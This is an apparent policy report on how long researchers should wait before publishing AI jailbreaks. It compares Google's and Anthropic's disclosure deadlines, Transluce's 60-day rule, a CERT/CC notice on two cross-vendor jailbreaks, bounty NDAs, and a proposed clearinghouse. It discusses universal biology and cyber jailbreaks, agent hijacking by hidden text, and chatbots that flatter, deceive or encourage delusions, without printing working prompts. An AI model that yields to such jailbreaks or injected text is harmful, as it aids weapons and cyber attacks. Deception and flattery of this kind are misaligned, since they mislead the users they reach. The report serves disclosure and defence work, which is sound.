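| Google, 30-day rule from January 2028 | 31 March | 31 March |

Under the current 90-day rule, a vendor that releases its patch on 20 May leaves users ten days to install it before the details are published. Under the 30-day rule, the details would be public for 50 days before the patch was released.

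Google gives three reasons, all involving large language models. Attackers who use these models find flaws faster, so they are more likely to find the same flaw during the embargo. They can also turn a patch into a working attack almost immediately, because the patch shows where the flaw was. Withholding the details for another month therefore hides little from attackers and may give users a false sense of security. Finally, the team now finds several flaws a week in products where it used to find a few a year, and it can't negotiate over each one.

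The security expert Himanshu Anand had already questioned the 90-day window. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that he thinks its assumptions no longer hold, including the assumption that whoever finds a flaw is probably the only person who knows about it.

Vendors told Google that a sudden switch to a 30-day deadline would reveal unfixed flaws to attackers, and that companies with no hope of meeting the deadline might stop trying. Google responded by phasing in the change. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins, quoted in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, expects maintainers to burn out and give up. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Project Zero to Cut Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days by 2028*, Ivan Milenkovic of the security company Qualys called the vendors' objection fair, but said the alternative was to let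 attackers set the deadline.

### Do deadlines make vendors faster?

Google's records offer some evidence that 90-day disclosure deadlines work. By 29 July 2025, Google Project Zero had set a 90-day deadline for 2,131 flaws and had published only 95 without a patch. It counts the other 95.5% as fixed under deadline.

That percentage includes fixes that arrived during the two-week extension. Since Google introduced the extension in February 2015, vendors have fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days, or about 85%. They fixed another 238 during the extension, and Google published the remaining 60 before they were fixed. So vendors fixed 80% of the flaws still open on day 90 within the next two weeks. This suggests they plan their work around the deadline, although it doesn't show how long they would have taken without one.

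Google's only evidence that disclosure deadlines make vendors act faster comes from comparisons with the past. One vendor became 40% faster over seven years at responding to reports about the same product, and another doubled the frequency of its security updates. Google chose both examples and doesn't name the companies. Many vendors were probably getting better at security over the same period for other reasons.

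In the failed experiment of 2020, vendors had a reason to finish before day 90, but they mostly didn't. A deadline seems to get repairs done on time, but not much sooner. If so, shortening the window is a more promising way to speed up repairs than rewarding vendors for finishing early, as long as they can meet the shorter deadline.

Some of the speed may also come from delaying other repairs. Google acknowledges that some vendors have put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline. Vendors warned in 2026 that a harsh deadline could make them fix flaws reported by Google before more severe ones. If more researchers set deadlines, as Google recommends, a deadline would do less to move any one report ahead of the others.

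A project that receives dozens of reports at once may also have too few staff to meet any deadline, whether it is 30 days or 90. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had used its Claude models to find and report 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, and it knew of patches for 629 of the flaws, about 12%. That figure is not directly comparable with Google's 95.5%, because many of the deadlines may not have expired and Anthropic may not know of every patch.

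### AI companies as finders and as recipients

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* also sets a 90-day disclosure deadline for flaws reported to vendors and maintainers before 1 January 2027. For later reports, the deadline will normally be 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic may publish earlier if a patch comes out, and may add 14 days if a maintainer is making progress. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting, the target is seven days. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic will try to bring in an outside coordinator.

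Anthropic and Google agree that 90 days is now too long. Google no longer waits after a patch, whereas Anthropic will generally hold back the full technical details for another 30 days. Anthropic also gives vendors less time for the worst flaws, while Google refuses to set dates by severity, arguing that it doesn't affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Even if Google is right about that, expected harm depends on both the likelihood and the size of the damage, so severity makes the choice of date more important. But it doesn't settle which date is best. When a flaw is severe, each extra day of secrecy does more harm if attackers already know about it, and early publication does more harm if they don't.

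These deadlines don't apply to flaws in Anthropic's own systems. Outside researchers report those under Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which lists a separate address for jailbreaks from the one for ordinary security bugs. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write in AI Frontiers that AI companies decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee they will act on a finding. Some bounty contracts forbid publication altogether.

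Anthropic will give an open-source maintainer 30 days when it reports a serious flaw in their software, while a researcher who reports a jailbreak usually has to accept the AI company's timetable. Jailbreaks differ enough from software flaws to justify different rules, but AI companies also benefit from having no deadline, so their practice is poor evidence that jailbreaks can't have one.

### Transluce's 60 days

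Independent evaluators can set a disclosure window without waiting for vendors. Transluce, a nonprofit that investigates how AI systems behave, did so in August 2026. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* divides its researchers' findings into security vulnerabilities and behavioural flaws.

To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible and widely agreed to be undesirable. It must also give malicious people meaningful help in causing concrete harm in the near term, and it must have a specific, feasible technical fix. Transluce puts ordinary cybersecurity flaws in this category, along with a small minority of weaknesses in safeguards. It gives universal jailbreaks as an example because they work so broadly that someone could use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

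Transluce generally tells the developer of a publicly available system about a security vulnerability first, and the public no more than 60 days later. Transluce and the developer may agree on a longer period if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. If the flaw may transfer to other systems, Transluce may also tell the developers of those systems and the platforms that host them.

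Most other problems with a model's behaviour, such as flattering users, deceiving them or giving harmful advice about mental health, count as behavioural flaws. For these, Transluce decides case by case whether to warn the developer before publishing. It considers whether a fix is feasible, whether the developer is likely to make one during the window, and whether secrecy would protect the public. If a chatbot encourages delusions, attackers gain little from learning about it, while users could switch to a safer product immediately, so a delay would mostly protect the company.

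The policy also has exceptions. Transluce may give no advance notice to developers that retaliate against researchers or don't offer them safe harbour. It may withhold dangerous details indefinitely, especially if nobody can patch the affected system. It may also keep some of the prompts it used secret so it can later test the fix on examples the developer hasn't seen.

Transluce wrote the policy to be consistent with AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on the minimum conditions for independent evaluations of AI. Under requirement 5.4, as Transluce describes it, evaluators must publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they discover. Developers then know in advance what an evaluator will do, but different evaluators might still use different windows. Transluce presents the 60 days as its own rule.

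Universal jailbreaks might fail the third test, that a specific and feasible fix exists. A developer could argue that it can block the reported prompt but has no fix for the underlying weakness. By Transluce's definition, the jailbreak might then be a behavioural flaw, which carries no promise of advance notice. Transluce presumably doesn't intend this, since it lists universal jailbreaks as security vulnerabilities. But its definition is consistent with that list only if blocking the reported technique counts as a fix.

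### One publication date for seven vendors

A jailbreak that transfers between models makes the window harder to manage. In 2025 CERT/CC coordinated the disclosure of two jailbreaks that affected chatbots from several companies. Its public notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025, VU#667211), lists the dates.

| Vendor | Notified in 2025 | Days until publication on 25 April | Statement in the notice |
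|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI, OpenAI | 6 March | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | 6 March | 50 | Dated 27 March |
| Meta | 18 March | 38 | None |
| X | 8 April | 17 | None |

Five vendors got slightly more than CERT/CC's usual 45 days, and X got 17. When several vendors share a publication date, a vendor notified late has less time, even if its model is just as vulnerable. Giving each vendor a full window from its own notification would have delayed publication further and given the first vendors time they may not have needed.

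DeepSeek was the only vendor whose statement CERT/CC included. The company said the report described a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural flaw, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC writes that various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the notice doesn't record which vendors made changes or when. The notice lists DeepSeek as unaffected by one of the jailbreaks and every other vendor's status as unknown.

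The notice shows that an outside coordinator can set AI companies a deadline and publish on schedule without their cooperation. It doesn't show that the deadline led to repairs. To show that, someone would have needed to test each model before and after and publish the results.

Secrecy also makes it harder for vendors to help each other. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argues that AI developers need a process for telling each other about serious risks and ways to reduce them. If the first vendor to receive a jailbreak shares the prompt and its fix, the others don't have to develop a fix from scratch. But Google Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties during an embargo, because it has seen such arrangements lead to leaks and slower patches. When a jailbreak works on seven vendors' models, sharing it helps more vendors but also gives more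 people the chance to leak it.

### How a jailbreak fix differs from a software patch

**Fixes to hosted models can reach users immediately.** Corvane's users don't have to install a retrained classifier, so the 30 days that Google used to allow for installing patches are unnecessary. If other companies also host the model and run their own safeguards, Corvane still has to get the fix to them, much as the chip maker does with its driver.

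**A server-side fix reveals less than a software patch.** Attackers can compare software before and after a patch to work out what the flaw was, which is why Google sees little point in withholding details afterwards. But attackers don't normally get a copy of a hosted model's classifiers. They can see that a prompt has stopped working, and can send more prompts to find out what else the vendor blocks, but the fix doesn't show them how the jailbreak worked. Publishing the details of a fixed jailbreak may therefore tell attackers much more than publishing those of a patched software flaw.

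**A fix may stop one prompt but not similar ones.** Blocking the reported jailbreaks of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol didn't rule out similar ones. Google Project Zero has also seen first attempts at software patches miss part of the problem or introduce a new flaw. But a programmer can often trace a software flaw to particular lines of code and correct them, while a jailbreak may depend on how a model responds to many different wordings.

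This makes it hard to decide when a new window should begin. Until November 2026, Google didn't start another 90 days if it found a variant of a flaw it had already reported. It added the variant to the original report, even if that report was public. Under this rule, a researcher could change a jailbreak prompt slightly and, if it still worked, publish it without warning the vendor. Starting a new window for every variation could keep the original jailbreak secret for years. A researcher could instead announce the weakness on the original date and give the vendor a new window before publishing the details of any variation that still works.

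**The flaw may return in a later model.** A software company normally keeps a patch in its next version, but an AI company may train its next model almost from scratch, so resistance to an old prompt may not carry over. Barton-Cooper's test of 23 models offers little sign that this happens often, but it covered only one prompt. A vendor can reduce the risk by testing the jailbreaks reported to it on every new model.

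**For downloaded models, a longer window only postpones publication.** Some companies publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that anyone can run a copy. The developer can improve the next release or the version on its own servers, but it can't change copies that others have downloaded. Waiting still makes sense if the same jailbreak works on hosted models, because their vendors can use the time to work on a defence. If it works only on downloaded models, publishing it may not help attackers much, because they can already retrain such models to obey harmful requests, as researchers have done in experiments.

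**A jailbreak can be ready to use.** If it is a prompt that anyone can copy and paste, publishing it may help people who couldn't have found it themselves. Google Project Zero argues that publishing a few unfixed flaws barely helps attackers in the short term, because its reports usually cover only one part of a longer attack, and an attacker skilled enough to build the rest could usually find another flaw instead. That argument applies poorly to a ready-made prompt, so Google's experience with missed deadlines is not a reason to publish a working jailbreak on day 90.

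**The people at risk are often not the customers.** When a browser flaw becomes public, users can install a patch, change a setting or stop using the browser. But closing a chatbot account doesn't protect anyone from an attacker who gets weapons advice from the chatbot. Disclosing a jailbreak is more useful to governments, other AI companies and businesses choosing a model, and it puts pressure on the vendor. Schneier's argument that companies neglect flaws when the harm falls on others may apply even more strongly to jailbreaks, which can harm people who never used the product.

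### Do fixes take weeks or years?

Google has declined to handle jailbreaks through a disclosure programme, even though it enforces strict deadlines on other companies' software. According to AI Frontiers, Google says that fixing such issues "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this, arguing that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

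The two sides may mean different kinds of fix. Training a model to recognise harmful requests however people phrase them could take years, and no vendor has managed it completely. Training a classifier to block a known technique is much faster. Anthropic did it within three weeks of Fable 5's release, but a vendor under less pressure might reasonably take longer in order to reduce false alarms.

Fable 5 supports Barton-Cooper and Gleave's view of how quickly a useful first repair can be made. AISI's repeated success against GPT-5.6 Sol supports Google's view that the underlying problem is hard. Software vendors also have flaws that need more fundamental changes, and they still receive reports with deadlines, so a hard problem isn't by itself a reason to have no window. Project Zero waited 216 days to disclose Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in the design of computer processors. By July 2025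 it had extended 10 of 2,103 deadlines in this way. Its experience suggests that researchers can make exceptions for unusually slow repairs and keep deadlines for everything else.

Google's new policy is also easier to apply to jailbreaks than the old one. Project Zero used to argue with vendors about whether a flaw counted as fixed, especially when the team couldn't inspect the running code. Safeguards on a company's servers pose the same problem. Because Full X no longer depends on whether the vendor has fixed the flaw, a researcher who used it for jailbreaks would only have to count the days. When Google publishes a flaw, it still plans to say whether the flaw is fixed. A jailbreak researcher could do the same by reporting how often the prompt worked before and after the repair.

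### Shorter or longer than 90 days?

The differences from software affect the window in opposite directions.

| Fact | Favours |
|---|---|
| The vendor can update a hosted model without waiting for users | A shorter window |
| Others may find the same jailbreak soon | A shorter window |
| The vendor has little commercial reason to hurry | A shorter window, or at least a fixed one |
| The jailbreak affects several vendors, some of which hear late | A longer window |
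| The vendor needs to test for variations and false alarms | A longer window |
| Anyone could use the published prompt immediately | A longer window for the prompt, possibly without end |
| Attackers already have copies of the model | Neither, because waiting doesn't protect those copies |

The chance that someone else finds the jailbreak varies widely between models. FAR.AI estimated that attackers could find a jailbreak of Grok 4.5 for about $58. If so, keeping one secret for three months would probably achieve little. Secrecy might delay attackers for longer on the best-protected models, such as Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

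For a hosted model, 90 days seems longer than a vendor should need to block a reported technique. Transluce's 60-day window is a reasonable default, with extra time if several vendors are affected or a repair causes too many false alarms. Thirty days might be enough for a well-staffed company, but the main example of such a fast repair comes from a company whose product was offline until the repair was finished. Nobody seems to have published repair times for a large number of jailbreaks, so any specific deadline is partly a guess.

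Researchers also don't have to release everything on one date. Willis argued in 2025 that announcing a report's existence gives attackers no real help, since everyone knows complex software has flaws. Announcing a new jailbreak is similarly unhelpful to attackers if people already jailbreak the chatbot every week. But if a model has no known universal jailbreak, the announcement could encourage attackers by showing that one can be found. A researcher could reduce this risk by giving the vendor a few weeks to respond before announcing the jailbreak, and could still announce it long before releasing any details.

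Hanna sent her report to Corvane on 2 March, so a 90-day window would end on 31 May and a 60-day window on 1 May. Corvane closed the report on 20 April. Even the 60-day window would leave her 11 days after that to check whether her prompt, and a few variations of it, still work.

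## Where can a jailbreak be reported, and on what terms?

A disclosure window usually starts when the vendor receives the report, so a researcher first needs somewhere to send it. Corvane, the imaginary vendor, answered Hanna within two days. Among real vendors, Anthropic accepts jailbreak reports in four ways. OpenAI pays well for reports of one kind of jailbreak and rejects most others. Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from the programmes they use to accept reports of other flaws.

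Some channels pay tens of thousands of dollars, but researchers who use them may have to give up the right to publish the jailbreak or to warn other companies about it.

### The channels compared

| Channel | What it accepts | Who may submit | Payment | NDA and publication | Telling other vendors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks that get past its classifiers | Accepted applicants | Up to $35,000 | NDA; no publication without consent, even after a fix | Unclear; the NDA seems to require consent |
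| Anthropic's biology form | Universal biology jailbreaks | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Anthropic's safety email address | Jailbreaks and other safety problems | Anyone | None mentioned | No NDA mentioned; Anthropic asks finders of security flaws to agree on timing | Encouraged for security flaws |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone | None | No NDA; publication at an agreed time | Allowed |
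| OpenAI's Bio Bounty | Universal biology jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | Accepted applicants | $50,000, or less for a partial win | NDA | Unclear |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Hijacked AI agents, leaks of company secrets, account abuse; generally not jailbreaks | The public | Only case by case for anything outside the listed categories | No special terms for jailbreaks | No special terms for jailbreaks |
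| Google | No jailbreaks in its disclosure programme; feedback buttons and a legal form in its products | Any user | None | No coordinated process | No coordinated process |
| Meta | No jailbreaks in its disclosure programme | – | – | – | – |
| SpaceXAI | No jailbreaks in its bounty; an email address for problems with models | Anyone | None mentioned | None mentioned | Not mentioned |

Most of the entries for Anthropic and OpenAI come from the companies' own pages. The terms of Anthropic's cyber programme and the entries for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI come from an article in AI Frontiers, in which Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that all these companies should change their practice.

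Anthropic gives participants in its biology bounty free access to a version of its most advanced model, protected by the same classifiers as the public version. Participants have permission to attack these safeguards, but may use the access only for authorised testing. They can submit reports at any time, and Anthropic alone decides whether a jailbreak reveals enough to earn a reward.

Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* (2026) links to a form for universal biology jailbreaks, and the company's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* gives an email address for jailbreaks in general. Barton-Cooper and Gleave claim that researchers outside the bounty programmes have nowhere safe to send a jailbreak involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, which is too strong in Anthropic's case. Their criticism is fairer about what happens after a report is sent. Anthropic promises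 to acknowledge reports of security flaws within three business days, but the policy excludes model testing, so it is unclear whether the promise covers an emailed jailbreak.

The cyber programme has clearer terms. Anthropic launched it when Fable 5 returned in July 2026 and runs it through HackerOne, a company that handles flaw reports for vendors. AI Frontiers considers it much more open than the usual arrangement, though it covers only one model and one domain.

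### What OpenAI turns away

OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty in March for risks that don't count as ordinary security flaws. The programme pays for attacks in which hidden text takes control of someone else's AI agent, if they work at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, though it may make an exception for flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a specific fix.

OpenAI's reason seems to be that jailbreaks are hard to fix. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse* quotes the company as saying it wants to reward bug fixes and can't pay for general product improvements. But hijacked agents can also be hard to fix, and OpenAI accepts reports of them. Unlike a jailbreak, a hijacked agent harms OpenAI's own customer, which gives the company a stronger commercial reason to prevent it.

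A universal jailbreak that gets GPT-5.6 to help with cyberattacks falls outside OpenAI's biology bounty, and the Safety Bug Bounty would accept it only as an exception. AISI could report such jailbreaks directly because it was working with OpenAI before launch. An independent researcher would need either that exception or a contact at the company. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that they have needed personal contacts to get vendors' attention.

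OpenAI pays reasonably well for the jailbreaks it does reward. A universal biology jailbreak earns $50,000. By comparison, Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that critical software flaws in OpenAI's main products earn a base reward of up to $30,000, and exceptional ones up to $100,000 before bonuses.

### Google, Meta and SpaceXAI

Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the reporting tools built into Google's products. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but gets no acknowledgement and can't track the report. A user can also report an answer as illegal, on a form that warns that Google may take no action. Both tools are for complaints about particular answers and have no place to explain a technique that produces hundreds of them.

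SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. When Barton-Cooper used it in October 2025 to report a universal jailbreak, he received only an automated reply, so he couldn't tell whether anyone had read his report.

Published safety grades don't reflect these differences, so they are little help to a researcher choosing where to send a jailbreak. AI Frontiers cites the Summer 2026 Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies. In the risk assessment category, which covers much more than reporting, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI all got a C+, although only Anthropic and OpenAI have dedicated channels for jailbreaks. Meta got a D+ and SpaceXAI a D−.

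### Going through an intermediary

A researcher can also report a jailbreak to a third party. Mozilla's 0DIN runs a bounty for jailbreaks of many companies' models and publishes some submissions under its own research terms and disclosure policy. Ten entries in its *Public Disclosures* each describe a jailbreak in a few sentences. Four of these jailbreaks affected multiple models, and six affected OpenAI's image generator, DALL-E 3. 0DIN rated all ten low in severity, so they don't show how it would handle a universal jailbreak for biological weapons.

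Contests are another option. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prize money for new ways to jailbreak leading companies' models. A contest suits people who want to look for jailbreaks with permission, but it is less useful to someone like Hanna, who already has a jailbreak and needs the vendor to fix it.

### What the NDAs forbid

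Participants in Anthropic's biology bounty may say publicly that the programme exists and that they belong to it. They may not reveal any jailbreak, "even resolved ones", without Anthropic's permission. They must also keep quiet about the test questions, the classifiers, the models and the other participants.

Closing a report therefore doesn't free the researcher to publish. If Corvane had the same terms and Hanna had signed them, she would need Corvane's consent to publish even years after her report closed on 20 April and the 90-day window ended on 31 May.

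Anthropic may use, store, share and publish whatever participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them. It could therefore publish a jailbreak while the person who found it still needed permission to discuss it. By contrast, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets deadlines for publishing flaws the company finds in other people's software.

The NDA for the GPT-5.5 round of OpenAI's biology bounty covers all prompts, answers, findings and communications. Because it covers communications, researchers can't publish emails showing how OpenAI treated them, even if it took six months to respond or rejected a serious finding. The permanent programme that replaced this round also requires an NDA.

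Barton-Cooper and Gleave consider it unclear whether these contracts let a researcher warn another company about a jailbreak that also works on its model. In its disclosure policy, Anthropic encourages researchers to report a shared flaw to every affected AI company and promises never to restrict reports about other services, but its bounty rules forbid disclosing any jailbreak outside the programme. A cautious researcher would probably have to assume that the signed contract takes priority and, before joining, should get written permission to warn other vendors.

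### Do vendors need such broad NDAs?

There is a good case for some secrecy. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak before the vendor fixes it, attackers can use it immediately. Even after the fix, the answers it produced may be dangerous, because instructions for a weapon still work. The prompt may also help attackers find a variation that the fix misses. Bounty participants also see things the public doesn't, including test questions the vendor may want to reuse.

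None of this explains why researchers can't disclose that a universal jailbreak existed or how long the vendor took to fix it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the NDAs do more to protect companies' reputations than the public. That fairly describes the parts that cover resolved findings, but it doesn't establish the companies' motive, since a blanket ban is also simpler to enforce than one that requires both sides to agree on which details are dangerous.

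Katie Moussouris, who criticised the government's response to the Fable 5 jailbreak, asks in AI Frontiers why anyone would sign an NDA "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", especially without a guarantee of payment. Her concern is realistic, because Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, and OpenAI promised its full GPT-5.5 reward only to the first person to answer all five questions. Someone who did the same work a week later could get no money and still be permanently barred from discussing it.

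If good researchers refuse these terms, vendors hear about fewer jailbreaks. AI Frontiers notes that many commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, criticised the GPT-5.5 bounty. One wrote that the work matched their interests but that signing an NDA in this area was "a lot to ask". Forum comments are weak evidence of how many skilled researchers the terms deter. A vendor could learn more by asking accepted applicants who never signed why they didn't.

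Anthropic's cyber programme shows that a vendor can accept reports of serious jailbreaks without an NDA. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure made it more open than the biology bounty, because the suspension of Fable 5 gave Anthropic an urgent reason to show that it handled cyber jailbreaks properly. The timing fits, but the programmes may differ for other reasons. Security researchers already expect to publish, and software owners can patch a flaw that a jailbroken model finds, whereas there is no equivalent patch to protect people from a new pathogen. Anthropic also gives participants in the biology bounty confidential questions and special access, which need some protection. These differences justify stricter rules for biology, but not a ban on ever mentioning a fixed jailbreak.

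Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a narrower contract. It would keep full prompts and harmful answers secret, but let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or an agreed period. Researchers could also inform governments and any other vendor whose model has the same weakness. This would preserve most of the protection that NDAs offer. It would still be difficult to decide how general a description has to be, since a single sentence can sometimes reveal the idea behind a jailbreak.

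### Safe harbour for people who break the usage policy

To find a jailbreak, a researcher has to ask a model for things its usage policy prohibits. The vendor could close the researcher's account or, in principle, take legal action. Safe harbour promises are meant to remove the legal threat, but vendors wrote most of them with ordinary security flaws in mind.

Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its policy, and reserves the right to judge who qualifies. The policy excludes adversarial testing of Anthropic's models, but a few lines later the company welcomes reports of jailbreaks. A researcher could reasonably conclude that they are invited to report a jailbreak but have no clear promise of legal protection for the testing they did to find it.

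HackerOne lists general safe harbour and safe harbour for AI research separately. Its record of an older Anthropic disclosure programme marks the first as true and leaves the second blank. A blank field isn't a refusal, but a researcher who saw only that the programme had safe harbour might wrongly assume that it covered jailbreaks. Anthropic closed the programme to new reports in May (Anthropic, 2026), and reports now go to a different one.

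A promise not to sue doesn't prevent an account ban. OpenAI may ban users who repeatedly seek prohibited help, and its monitoring can't always distinguish researchers from attackers, because both send the same requests. Researchers in a bounty have permission to test, but someone who discovers a jailbreak by accident doesn't have permission to run fifty more requests to see whether it is universal.

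The risk grows when a jailbreak may affect several vendors. Before Hanna can tell other companies that her prompt works on their models, she has to try it there, which may break each company's rules. Corvane's safe harbour covers only Corvane. She could avoid the risk by sending them the prompt untested, but they may pay less attention to a report that doesn't show it working.

A useful safe harbour for jailbreaks would explicitly cover model testing, protect researchers from losing their accounts as well as from lawsuits, and define how much testing is reasonable. It would still need limits, since researchers can often show that a jailbreak works by providing a few redacted answers, without collecting complete weapons instructions.

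### Does fear of liability keep vendors quiet?

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think legal risk may help explain why some reports go unanswered. AI Frontiers cites legal scholars who warned in 2024 that companies might avoid documenting the risks of their models, because victims could later use the documents to show negligence. If a vendor investigates a jailbreak and rates it severe, and someone then uses it in an attack, the vendor's assessment could become evidence against it.

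As evidence that companies worry about liability, they cite OpenAI's April 2026 testimony in support of SB 3444, a bill to limit AI developers' liability for mass harm. Anthropic opposed the bill, and OpenAI backed away from it after a public backlash. OpenAI's testimony shows that it cared about lawsuits over its models, but not that any company ignored a jailbreak report for that reason. OpenAI pays people to send it biology jailbreaks, so fear of liability hasn't stopped it from creating records of them.

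Ignoring reports may not protect a vendor. An email with an automated reply already shows that the report arrived, and a victim's lawyer could argue that doing nothing with it was worse than grading it badly. A company has the most incentive to stay silent when it can plausibly claim it never received a usable report, which is easier without a proper reporting channel. Too few staff or a badly monitored inbox would also produce silence, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave acknowledge.

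Lawmakers could weaken the incentive by making it risky to ignore a report and safer to act on one. For example, a court could treat a quick, documented fix as evidence of reasonable care. Without some such protection, a rule that penalises only vendors with detailed records would reward vendors for not keeping them.

### When one jailbreak affects several vendors

Suppose Hanna's prompt works on the models of Corvane and six other companies. She has to find seven reporting channels, possibly apply to several, and explain the same problem seven times. One company may require an NDA that seems to forbid her from telling the next. The company she contacts last will have the least time to respond before publication, as happened to X in the disclosure that CERT/CC coordinated in 2025.

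An attacker has none of these problems and can try the prompt on every vendor's models in an afternoon. AI Frontiers cites reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to help them build weapons and plan attacks. A jailbreak that one vendor has fixed but others haven't heard about is still useful to such a group.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore propose a clearinghouse, an independent organisation that would receive jailbreak reports for the whole industry. It would have four functions.

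It would accept reports year-round from users and outside researchers. It would verify people's identities and have them sign the narrower kind of NDA before they could submit. These requirements would screen out some bad actors, but they might also keep out people who work under pseudonyms, such as Pliny the Liberator.

It would grade every report on one severity scale developed with the vendors. Outside specialists would check the cases that look serious. For example, biologists would judge whether a model's answer would work.

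The clearinghouse would coordinate the fix and the publication date. All affected vendors and relevant government bodies would learn of the jailbreak at the same time and have the same limited period to respond. The clearinghouse would also help vendors share defences, for instance by hosting examples that they could all use to train their classifiers.

It would credit the finder, pay them a reward funded by the participating vendors, and help them publish after the embargo. It would also publish statistics for each model on how often people found jailbreaks, how serious they were and how long the fixes took. These figures would help researchers choose a disclosure window.

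### What already exists

CERT/CC already does for software much of what a jailbreak clearinghouse would do, and no single vendor can suppress a finding. In a 2025 notice, it extended the same process to chatbots. But CERT/CC was built to coordinate software flaws, and a jailbreak clearinghouse would also need specialists who can judge dangerous answers in biology and chemistry, and a way to pay finders.

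In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford, Princeton, Harvard, Northeastern and Carnegie Mellon released FLARE-AI, a tool for reporting AI flaws. According to AI Frontiers, it is open source and sends reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process. Hanna could then submit once instead of seven times. The tool gives researchers a place to send reports, but it doesn't provide grading, payment or shared defences. It is also at an early stage, and its usefulness depends on how well vendors respond to CERT/CC.

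The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body behind the shared severity rubric, has brokered an agreement that lets its members share information about jailbreaks and defences. A member that receives a report could warn the others within days, so the researcher wouldn't have to contact each one. But outsiders currently can't tell how much the members use the agreement, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the Forum to publish this. A vendor that isn't a member might not be warned at all.

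The Frontier Model Forum is better suited to sharing fixes than to deciding what the public learns. Its *AI-Cyber Workstream* describes a strict expert review of everything the group publishes on AI and cyber threats, because such publications can help attackers. That caution is reasonable, but the Forum's members are the companies whose failures a jailbreak report would reveal. An independent clearinghouse could use the Forum's agreement to distribute defences and still make its own decisions about severity and publication.

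### Would a clearinghouse become a target?

A clearinghouse would hold working jailbreaks for many models, including jailbreaks that vendors hadn't fixed yet. Anyone who broke in, or bribed an employee, could get all of them at once.

Part of this risk comes from telling several vendors, with or without a clearinghouse. Suppose ten people at each company see a report, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking it. The chance of a leak is about 1% with one vendor and 7% with seven. Adding ten people at a clearinghouse raises it only to about 8%. The more serious problem is that a break-in at the clearinghouse could expose every vendor's jailbreaks, rather than just those reported to one vendor.

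A clearinghouse wouldn't be the first organisation to hold a store of live attacks. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* claims that the programme had eleven jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 before the famous one became public, and describes testing each new model against everything that has worked in the past. The claim advertises 0DIN's services, and the number alone doesn't show how dangerous the jailbreaks were. The question is whether a clearinghouse would protect such attacks better than the bounty programmes, testing firms and vendors that hold them now.

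A clearinghouse could limit the damage by encrypting each report separately and deleting the full prompt once the last affected vendor has fixed the problem. Shared training data is harder to protect this way because vendors would want to keep it for years to test old jailbreaks on new models. A prompt that no longer works on one model may still work on another. For the most dangerous domains, sharing trained classifiers or descriptions of a defence may be safer than sharing a large set of working prompts.

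### Would vendors take part, and who would pay?

If only one company joined, the clearinghouse would publish that company's jailbreaks and repair times, while a competitor that stayed out might appear to have no problems. This is presumably why Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask vendors to promise to join a shared severity framework if their competitors do. Google considers disclosure programmes the wrong solution for jailbreaks, so at least one large company would probably need persuading.

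The clearinghouse could operate without every vendor's permission. It could send reports to companies that hadn't joined and say publicly if they didn't respond. But it would have less leverage than a software coordinator, because a responsible clearinghouse would rarely carry out a threat to publish a dangerous prompt. It would have to rely on embarrassing statistics, pressure from large customers, or governments that require vendors to respond.

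Funding creates another conflict of interest if vendors pay for the bounties, because they could threaten to withdraw when they dislike a grade. Fixing their contributions several years ahead would reduce that pressure, as would paying the grading staff with public money. Relying on unpaid reports would be cheaper, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an earlier argument by Anthropic that without well-paid legitimate channels, someone malicious who finds a jailbreak may sell it on the black market. By that argument, Anthropic's biology bounty reduces the risk of such sales, but its unpaid cyber programme does not.

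How much money a clearinghouse would need depends heavily on what it counts as a separate jailbreak. In FAR.AI's audit, 385 of the expert's 500 attacks on Grok 4.5 were universal in at least one domain. At Anthropic's top biology reward of $35,000 each, those alone would cost about $13.5 million, even though the model is easy to jailbreak. The clearinghouse would have to treat attacks that exploit the same weakness as one finding, and pay more for jailbreaks of well-protected models than for jailbreaks that are easy to find.

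## What may a researcher publish after the vendor closes the report?

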